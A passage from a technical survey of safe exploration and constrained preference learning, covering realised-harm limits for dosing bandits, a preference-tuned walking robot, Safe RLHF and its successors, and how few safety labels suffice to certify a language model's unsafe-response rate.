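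In the main setting, where the options form a convex set and the loss is linear, the better rate applies only when the safety limit doesn't change the best choice. That rate requires a positive margin, meaning that the best feasible option lies strictly within the limit. No option beyond the limit can then be better, because if one were, the learner could move slightly towards it and improve without breaking the limit. When safety and reward conflict, the best feasible option lies exactly on the limit and only the slower rate applies. Amani and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve that rate.

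### Realised harm

A limit τ on expected harm still allows harm to exceed τ in many individual trials. If a dose has an expected harm score of 0.5 and outcomes vary symmetrically around it, half of the patients suffer harm above 0.5.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the harm that actually occurs in each round. Their learner sees a patient's features φ and chooses a dose. A known function turns the dose into a strength g between 0 and 1, and the harm is

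g × (νᵀφ + noise)

The reward has the same form. To keep the harm within τ with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner chooses g so that

g × (νᵀφ + k√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where k measures the size of the noise. Since ν is unknown, the learner uses the highest value of νᵀφ that the data still allow.

Suppose a patient's expected harm score at full strength is 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is 0.5. A limit on expected harm allows a strength of 0.83. A limit on realised harm with δ = 0.01 allows only 0.55, so the patient gets a third less of the benefit. If the noise is Gaussian, the harm then exceeds the limit in only about 1 in 800 rounds, rather than the 1 in 100 that δ allows, because the formula also has to hold for other kinds of noise.

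The probability δ applies to each round separately, so δ = 0.01 would allow about 100 violations in 10,000 rounds. To have a 99 per cent chance of no violations in those rounds, the learner could set δ to one in a million. The strength in the example would then fall to 0.44, a fairly small reduction for so much more protection.

This learner doesn't need a separately tested starting option, because a dose of zero is always harmless. Zero doses teach it nothing, so it starts with the largest dose that would be safe under the worst weights it considers possible. The regret is at most of order

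(1 + H/τ) d√T

up to logarithmic factors, where H is the largest full-strength reward or harm score that the assumptions allow. The limit τ takes the place of the margin τ − c₀, since the harm score at dose zero is zero. The bound doesn't depend on δ because it compares the learner with the best doses under the same limit. A stricter limit lowers the reward of both.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, harm exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds with their method, compared with 13 to 24 per cent with a method that limited only expected harm. They also tested their method on NASA battery data, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the harm. They fitted weights to half of the data and treated those as the true weights, so this was a simulation based on real measurements. They leave a thorough test on medical data for later.

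| Limit applies to | What the learner needs at the start | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm of the policy | a safe option | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T |
| Expected harm of each option tried | a safe option and blends with it | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T |
| Expected harm, never observed | a limit on the length of the weights, and the matrix B | √T or T^(2/3) in the number of rounds |
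| Realised harm in each round | a dose of zero that is harmless, and the size of the noise | (1 + H/τ) d√T |

### What cautious trials teach

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, small doses are as informative as large ones. The noise shrinks in proportion to the dose, so the learner can divide the result by the dose strength g and get the full-strength score with the usual amount of noise. This would fail if part of the noise came from the measuring instrument and didn't shrink with the dose. At a strength of 0.1, dividing by g would make the instrument's error ten times as large.

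People's answers to comparisons don't become more reliable when the two options are more alike, so caution makes each label less informative. Take the small instance with accuracy weight 2 and brevity weight 0.5. Suppose that responses go to live users and that a safety limit allows them to differ by at most 0.3 units of brevity, perhaps because a much shorter answer would leave out warnings. The feature difference is then z₂ = (0, 0.3) instead of (0, 1), and the information in one label about the brevity weight falls from 0.235 to

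0.3² × 0.249 = 0.022

This is about 10.5 times less. With 100 labels on this comparison, the standard error of the brevity weight rises from 0.21 to 0.67, which is more than the weight itself. The chance of getting the sign of the weight wrong rises from less than 1 per cent to about 23 per cent. For the weight to be two standard errors from zero, about 715 labels are needed instead of 68.

The same restriction would reduce the information from the accuracy comparison by a factor of only 5.1, because its answers also become less predictable. For near-ties, the information is proportional to the square of the length. Amani and colleagues find the same quadratic relationship in their first phase, where halving the radius of the safe region quadruples the number of random trials needed when the margin is known.

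Both options in a comparison have to be safe, which further restricts what the learner can compare. If it compares a new option with its starting option, the difference z between them can be no longer than the largest safe step from the start. Comparing two new options on opposite sides of the start can double that length. When reward gaps are small, a label from such a comparison can provide up to four times as much information.

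If the safety limit rules out a direction entirely, as in the dangerous dose example, the trials provide no information about its weight. A prior or a penalty on long weight vectors would still produce an estimate of the accuracy weight, but that estimate would come from the prior or penalty rather than the labels.

The final policy doesn't need the missing accuracy weight if the safe responses to each prompt are equally accurate. The gap is more serious if the learner couldn't reach some safe options from its starting point, or if the developer later relaxes the limit. The policy would then rank options using a weight that nobody has measured.

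### Information from outside the trials

A developer can get some of the missing information without running dangerous trials, such as by having annotators compare hypothetical answers. A pharmacist can compare the safe answer with the one that recommends a dangerous dose, and no patient sees either. The label then provides the full 0.105 units of information about the accuracy weight.

Asking a pharmacist to compare hypothetical responses shows which one the pharmacist prefers, but not what would happen if patients received it. The pharmacist may know that a recommended dose is too high without knowing how many patients would take it. People may also misjudge a robot's movement if they only see it on video, because they can't tell how close the robot would feel. Hypothetical examples are therefore better for learning what people value than how often something goes wrong.

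Comparing software agents can require running them, because their actions may matter more than their written answers. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause restricted what its models could try, but it did not concern preference labelling.

Simulation shows what happens after an action only as accurately as the simulator models it. Suppose the robot simulator can be wrong about a controller's harm score by up to 0.1. The new controller, which scores 0.45, would then have a pessimistic score of 0.55 even after unlimited simulated runs. The learner could start real trials with the new controller's share at 86 per cent instead of 37.5 per cent, but would still need about 470 real trials to admit it on its own, compared with 550 without the simulator. The simulator is more useful for ruling out controllers far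 beyond the limit.

Existing data can save more if they come from the same conditions. Records equivalent to 100 trials of the new controller would also allow a share of 86 per cent at the start and would cut the number of further trials to about 335. But if the records came from easier conditions and understated the harm by 0.1, a controller with a true score of 0.55 would look as safe as one with 0.45, and with enough such records the learner would admit it immediately. Old data also tend to have the same gaps as new trials, because a careful operator would have avoided the same dangerous options. Accident reports do cover those options, but they usually describe the worst outcomes and rarely record how often the same action went well.

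### A walking robot

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) combined simulation with real trials and accepted a weaker form of safety. A four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles. A safety filter changed the robot's speed and direction when it came too close to one, and four settings determined how cautious the filter was. The learner had to find which of 13,310 combinations of these settings a user liked best.

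Provably safe settings existed in theory, but they accounted for the worst possible error in every part of the system at once. In simulation, the robot stayed safe with these settings but made no progress towards its goal. The practical argument against insisting on a guarantee is that a robot that hardly moves gives the learner no information about how people want it to walk.

In each round, the learner tried three combinations of settings. The user compared the resulting runs and also marked each one as safe or unsafe. The learner estimated a single score for every combination from both kinds of feedback, and a run counted as unsafe if its score was below a threshold. For the next round, it considered only combinations with

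estimated score − ½ × standard deviation > threshold

and picked three of them by Thompson sampling. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, a combination that only just passes has a 31 per cent chance of being unsafe. The rule therefore avoids settings that are probably unsafe, whereas LC-LUCB excludes every option that might be. It also doesn't need a known safe option and picks its first three combinations at random. On artificial problems, the rule reduced the number of unsafe trials and hardly affected how accurately the learner found the best option.

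Learning took 30 rounds in simulation, then seven with the real robot indoors and three outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 runs. Cosner and colleagues report "only minor safety violations" in the simulation. With the final settings, the robot passed between the obstacles, and the researchers also tested these settings on other obstacle arrangements.

The preferred settings changed at each stage. One of them, which controls how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, rose from 3 in simulation to 4 indoors and 5 outdoors. This suggests that simulation gave the learner a good starting point but not the final settings, although with so few real runs, some of the change could be due to chance. Cosner and colleagues didn't test a different learning method on the real robot, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but not how many unsafe runs it prevents.

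They justify the weaker rule by noting that the filter gives some protection whenever all four settings are positive, so a bad choice is undesirable but not catastrophic. However, three of the settings could be zero, and the settings preferred indoors included a zero. The robot's low top speed of 0.3 metres per second probably did as much as the filter to make mistakes tolerable.

The single score is also a limitation because it assumes that people prefer every safe run to every unsafe one. It can't represent a fast run that a user enjoys watching but considers too risky. A learner with separate reward and harm weights could represent such a run and still exclude it.

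## Collecting reward and harm labels for language models

In *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues collect separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harm. Annotators choose the more helpful response in one set and the more harmful response in the other. The researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to each set, so that one model gives every response a reward r and the other gives it a harm score h. The policy should then maximize reward without exceeding the harm limit τ.

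Safe RLHF limits the policy's average harm score. Ideally, every response would meet the limit, but this is hard to enforce when training a neural network.

### How the multiplier enforces the limit

The Lagrangian turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

L(π, α) = average reward − β × drift from the starting model − α × (average harm − τ)

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy π for the current multiplier α, treating r − αh as an ordinary reward.
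2. Measure the policy's average harm and replace α with α + η(average harm − τ), or with zero if that is negative.

The step size η controls how quickly the penalty reacts.

Suppose a language model can give a detailed answer with reward 2 and harm 1, or a cautious one with reward 1 and harm −1. The limit on average harm is 0, the starting model gives each answer half the time, and β = 0.5. When the harm penalty α is 0, the best policy gives the detailed answer 88 per cent of the time, and its average harm is 0.76. With a step size of η = 0.5, the first update raises α to 0.38 and the second raises it to 0.498, close to its final value of 0.5. At α = 0.5, the policy gives each answer half the time, so its average harm is 0 and it meets the limit exactly.

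With β = 0.1 and the same step size, the process never settles. The policy now reacts so strongly that α eventually swings between about 0.25 and 0.75, and the policy gives the detailed answer either 99 per cent of the time or less than 1 per cent. The average harm over many rounds is zero, but every second policy breaks the limit. A step size of 0.05 would fix this here, but the right step size is harder to calculate for a real language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that such alternating methods often fail to converge.

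*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids the alternation by finding α before training the policy. For a given α, the highest achievable value of L is

average over prompts of β log E[exp((r − αh)/β)] + ατ

where E averages over responses from the starting model. The right α minimises this expression, so the developer can estimate it from the starting model's responses and train the policy only once. The estimate can be poor when β is small. At β = 0.1, a response whose r − αh is one unit higher counts 22,000 times as much, so a few rare responses can determine the result.

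### What comparisons leave to safety labels

Suppose annotators call response B more harmful than response A 73 per cent of the time. The gap between their harm scores is then 1, but the scores of A and B could be −1.5 and −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 1.5. If the limit is 0, both responses satisfy it in the first case, only A does in the second, and neither does in the third. More comparisons would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which case is true.

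Safe RLHF therefore also collects labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe. The usual model sets the limit at zero and assumes that an annotator calls a response unsafe with probability σ(h).

The number of safety labels the learner needs depends on whether the limit applies to average harm or to every response. For a given α, the best policy depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, because a constant added to all of those scores cancels. Comparisons can therefore determine the best policy for every α, and safety labels are needed only to find the α that brings average harm down to the limit. A limit on every response requires many more safety labels, because the learner must also find the unknown constant for each prompt.

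A limit on the average harm score can also permit more harm than it appears to. Suppose 90 per cent of a policy's responses have a harm score of −2 and the rest have a 6. The average is −1.2, well within a limit of zero, but annotators would call 21 per cent of the responses unsafe. A limit on the share of unsafe responses would be easier to interpret.

### When a ranking underestimates harm

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that Bradley–Terry models tend to underestimate average harm in robotics. One accident can lead to others, so a few movements may cause far more harm than the rest, but the models tend to learn a more symmetric spread of harm scores. The same problem could affect language models.

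For example, suppose that 90 per cent of movements are 1 unit below the limit and 10 per cent are 20 units above it. The true average is 1.1 above the limit. If the model puts the dangerous movements only 5 units above, its estimated average is 0.4 below the limit, and the learner accepts the policy. Comparisons hardly reveal the mistake. With the model's gap of 6, annotators would pick the safer movement as more harmful about once in 400 comparisons, and with the true gap of 21 they would almost never do so. Very unequal pairs are poor choices for learning a reward because they lose information in the same way. If people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough labels would correct the estimate, but the learner may need a great many.

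The paper's remedy, called a dead zone, changes how the model learns from safety labels. For a movement labelled unsafe, it replaces log σ(h) in the likelihood with

log σ(h − δ)

where δ is positive. This pushes the scores of unsafe movements further above the limit. For a movement with a current score of 2, setting δ = 2 raises the strength of the push from 0.12 to 0.5. The paper also adds a term that rewards variation in the harm scores, because nearly equal scores give the policy little guidance. It trains the harm model on existing labels first and refines it with new ones during policy training, which reduces the work for annotators.

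The paper proves that the dead zone gives unsafe movements higher scores than the ordinary loss does. This makes the learner more cautious, but it doesn't measure how harmful the worst movements are. In the example, the dangerous movements need an average score above 9 before the learner detects the violation, and a developer can't work out from comparisons which δ achieves that. If annotators call a movement unsafe half the time, the dead zone also changes the score that the safety labels alone would give it from zero to δ/2. In the paper's experiments on standard robotics tasks, the method still did better than existing ones on both safety and reward.

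### When a ranking misplaces safe responses

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. K responses to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 possible comparisons but only K safety labels. A harmless response may then receive an unsafe score only because it is slightly more harmful than the others.

Comparisons alone can't cause this, because fitting the safety labels can lower all the scores together without changing the fit to the comparisons. Adding a penalty on large scores can cause it, because the penalty limits that shift. Suppose five responses are all safe, annotators compare every pair once without mistakes, and training adds a penalty of half the sum of the squared scores. The fitted scores are then −1.27, −0.83, −0.40, 0.02 and 0.45, so the model gives the last response a 61 per cent probability of being unsafe.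 If training instead counts each safety label once for every comparison that includes the response, all five scores are negative. The dead-zone method does this by storing its safety labels with each pair. The imbalance therefore depends on how the developer weights the data and can be avoided.

Pandit and colleagues fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to classify single responses as safe or unsafe, instead of using harm comparisons. They count a response as unsafe if it could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's intention. The classifier outputs a probability, so its average over responses estimates the share that are unsafe.

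They also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed one and penalise only harm above the limit:

average reward − α × max(0, average harm − τ)

In the example with a detailed and a cautious answer at β = 0.5, any α above 0.5 now gives exactly the right policy. An ordinary penalty with α = 0.6 would be too strict, and the policy would give the detailed answer only 40 per cent of the time. The developer therefore needs only a large enough α and doesn't have to know the best value.

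To guarantee that the policy exceeds the limit by at most ε, α must be at least 2R/ε, where rewards lie between −R and R. Their theorem gives only half that value, R/ε. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows α = 10. Suppose one option has a reward of −1 and just meets the limit, while another has a reward of 1 and exceeds it by 0.19. Their penalised rewards are −1 and −0.9, so the policy picks the second option, which exceeds the limit by almost twice ε. The guarantee also concerns average harm as measured by the classifier, so it can't certify that any particular response is safe.

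On Pandit and colleagues' own test set, the classifier agreed with people's safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time. They report that it was roughly eight times as efficient as Safe RLHF's harm model at identifying unsafe responses. Safe RLHF's model often reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave a score of 0.80, meaning unsafe, to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, while the new classifier gave the same reply 0.05. Human judges preferred the final policy in about 60 per cent of comparisons. Because the new method changes the training data, the kind of label and the penalty all at once, this figure doesn't show how much the safety labels contributed.

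### Training on both sets without a separate harm model

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a harm model and a policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce this to two language models by extending direct preference optimisation. They first train a policy π_r on the helpfulness comparisons alone. For a given α, the best policy π that also takes harm into account then satisfies

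h(x, y) = (β/α) log [π_r(y)/π(y)] + constant

The harm score is therefore implicit in how much less often π gives a response than π_r does. Du and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood for the harm comparisons, where the constant cancels, and adjust π directly.

Under this formula, a policy can also react strongly to small differences in harm. With β = 0.1 and α = 2, the values in Du and colleagues' experiments, a harm gap of 1 changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Annotators would still label the less harmful response as the more harmful one in 27 per cent of cases.

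To update α, the learner samples responses from the current policy and asks several people whether each is safe. It converts the share of "unsafe" answers for each response into log-odds and averages these over the responses. After K rounds, the learner picks one of the K policies at random. The theorem bounds the expected harm of this random choice, so individual policies may still break the limit.

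The conversion to log-odds fails when everyone agrees. If ten people judge a response and each has a 5 per cent chance of calling it unsafe, all ten call it safe 60 per cent of the time. The estimated log-odds are then minus infinity, and the average over all the sampled responses is also minus infinity, or undefined if all ten people call another response unsafe. The learner would set α to zero and remove the safety penalty, and the next training step would divide by zero.

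The proof avoids this only by assuming, without stating it in the theorem, that the learner asks enough people. The number of labels per response must exceed

log(2DNK/δ′)/σ(−C)²

where D is the number of prompt–response pairs, N is the number of sampled responses, δ′ is a quarter of the allowed error probability, and harm scores lie between −C and C. For 12,000 pairs, 100 sampled responses, 20 rounds and an error probability of 5 per cent, this is about 1,550 labels per response if C = 2 and 490,000 if C = 5. A more practical solution is to add half a label to each side before taking the log-odds. Ten "safe" answers then give −3.0, close to the true value of −2.9.

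### Exploring both helpfulness and harm

The guarantee for existing data depends on coverage. If the data contain few comparisons involving the responses that a good policy would give, the estimates for those responses can be far off. Du and colleagues' online version collects new comparisons to fill the gaps. In each round, the learner

1. estimates r and h from all the comparisons so far;
2. trains a policy to maximise r + b_r − α(h − b_h), minus the drift penalty;
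3. updates α from new safety labels;
4. draws one response from this policy and one from a fixed baseline policy for each of many prompts, and has annotators compare them for helpfulness and for harm.

The bonuses b_r and b_h are large for responses with few labels. They raise the estimated helpfulness and harmlessness of these responses to the highest values consistent with the data.

This removes the need for existing data about the best policy's responses. With high probability, the bonuses are large enough that the learner doesn't underestimate the best policy, so it chooses another policy only if it estimates that policy to be at least as good. The remaining error comes from the bonuses on responses from the learner's own policies, which shrink when those responses are labeled in the next round.

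Du and colleagues' method is optimistic about harm, whereas LC-LUCB is cautious. Their theorem limits the average harm of the final policy, up to an error that shrinks with more data, but not the harm of the responses tried during learning. The method is therefore suitable only if annotators can judge harmful responses without anyone acting on them.

The theorem bounds the loss of reward and the excess harm. Apart from the error in the safety labels, both bounds shrink roughly like √(D/K), where K is the number of rounds and D is the number of prompt–response pairs. They treat each pair separately, so a label on one pair provides no information about similar ones, and the bounds become informative only once K exceeds D. The algorithm collects a number of comparisons per round that grows with K², so the total needed for informative bounds grows with D³. For 1,000 prompts with twelve responses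 each, D³ is 1.7 trillion, although such a pool contains only 66,000 different comparisons. D can be much larger, because a language model can write far more than twelve responses to a prompt.

The theorem has a more basic problem, because no baseline policy can satisfy one of its assumptions. With φ as a separate indicator for each prompt–response pair, the assumption requires that, for every policy and every direction v,

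average of (vᵀφ(x, y) − vᵀφ(x, y′))² ≥ g × average of (vᵀφ(x, y′))²

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the baseline and g is positive. Take v to be 1 for every response to one particular prompt and 0 for everything else. The left side is then always zero, because both responses answer the same prompt, but the right side is positive if that prompt ever occurs. This v is the constant that comparisons leave open, so the proof assumes that comparisons reveal something they can't. A proof based only on differences within prompts might avoid the problem, since the best policy for a given α depends on nothing else.

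The printed algorithm also differs from the proof because it subtracts the harm bonus in the formula for the implied harm score, while the proof requires adding it. This is probably a misprint, but a developer who implemented the printed version would get a policy that avoids responses whose harm is uncertain, when it should explore them.

### Experiments with existing labels

Du and colleagues did not test the online version. Their experiments start from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and use a public dataset with about 27,000 helpfulness comparisons. One version keeps α fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other adapts α for 20 training steps, using a released harm model in place of people's safety labels.

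Released reward and harm models also scored the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people are prone to answer falsely, both versions did better than all the alternatives. On the dataset's test prompts, a model trained with the original Safe RLHF method did better than either version, although it needed much more memory. GPT-4 also ranked the Safe RLHF model above both versions.

The appendix reports these scores on the dataset's test prompts, where higher is better in both columns:

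| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3, all helpfulness comparisons | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| α = 3, 1 per cent of them | 12.1 | −0.7 |
| Adaptive α, limit 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adaptive α, limit 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adaptive α, limit 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adaptive α, limit 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Du and colleagues chose a limit of 1.495 for the adaptive version and report that adapting α substantially improved performance. By these figures, however, the adaptive version did worse than a fixed α of 3 on both measures. The scores may be on different scales, but the paper describes them in the same way.

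Raising the harm limit from 1.495 to 1.5 increased helpfulness by 5.7 points. If annotators called responses unsafe with probability σ(h), as the theory assumes, they would call a response with a harm score of 1.495 unsafe about 82 per cent of the time. A score of zero from the released harm model therefore probably doesn't mark the point where people start calling responses unsafe. Du and colleagues picked the limit because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harm. To enforce a real safety requirement, a developer would have to check the harm model against people's safety labels.

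The most useful result for data collection is that 1 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons, about 270, gave nearly the same helpfulness as all 27,000, and harmlessness improved. Du and colleagues didn't reduce the harm comparisons in the same way, so we can't tell which kind of label was more valuable.

A simple calculation gives a starting point. The policy depends on r − αh, so an error in h counts α times as much as an error in r. If helpfulness and harm comparisons are equally informative and have the same price, the variance of r − αh is proportional to

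1/n_r + α²/n_h

for n_r helpfulness comparisons and n_h harm comparisons. This is smallest when n_h = αn_r. At α = 3, three quarters of the comparisons should therefore be about harm. If the prices differ, the best ratio n_h/n_r is α times the square root of the helpfulness price divided by the harm price. The learner doesn't know α at first, so it could split the first batch evenly and adjust later batches as α changes.

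### Certifying the final policy

A policy can meet an average harm limit in training and still break it in use, because the estimated harm scores may be wrong. A developer can check for this with safety labels not used in training. If annotators find no unsafe response among 299 new responses from the policy, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the policy's share of unsafe responses is below 1 per cent. This check requires no harm scores or Bradley–Terry model, and one label per response is enough if the limit applies to the share of responses that annotators call unsafe.

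The test often rejects policies that meet the limit. One that gives unsafe responses 0.5 per cent of the time has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. A developer who wants to test five policies and keep any that passes needs about 459 responses from each, because every extra test is another chance for a policy over the limit to pass by luck.

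Certifying a policy offline, from labels on another model's responses, is harder. The developer has to weight each labelled response by π(y)/π₀(y), the ratio of its probabilities under the new policy and the old model. Suppose one kind of response makes up 1 per cent of the old model's output but half of the new policy's. Only about ten of 1,000 old labels will be for this kind. Even if all ten are "safe", up to 26 per cent of such responses could be unsafe at 95 per cent confidence, which would make 13 per cent of the new policy's output unsafe. The 1,000 old labels therefore give a much weaker guarantee than 299 labels on the new policy's own responses.

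The developer can reduce this gap by choosing which old responses to label. If the old model's unlabelled output contains enough responses of the rare kind, labelling 299 of them and finding none unsafe would bring the upper limit for that kind down to 1 per cent. Either certificate applies only to prompts like those in the test. If users later send prompts designed to get around the model's safety training, the share of unsafe responses could be much higher.
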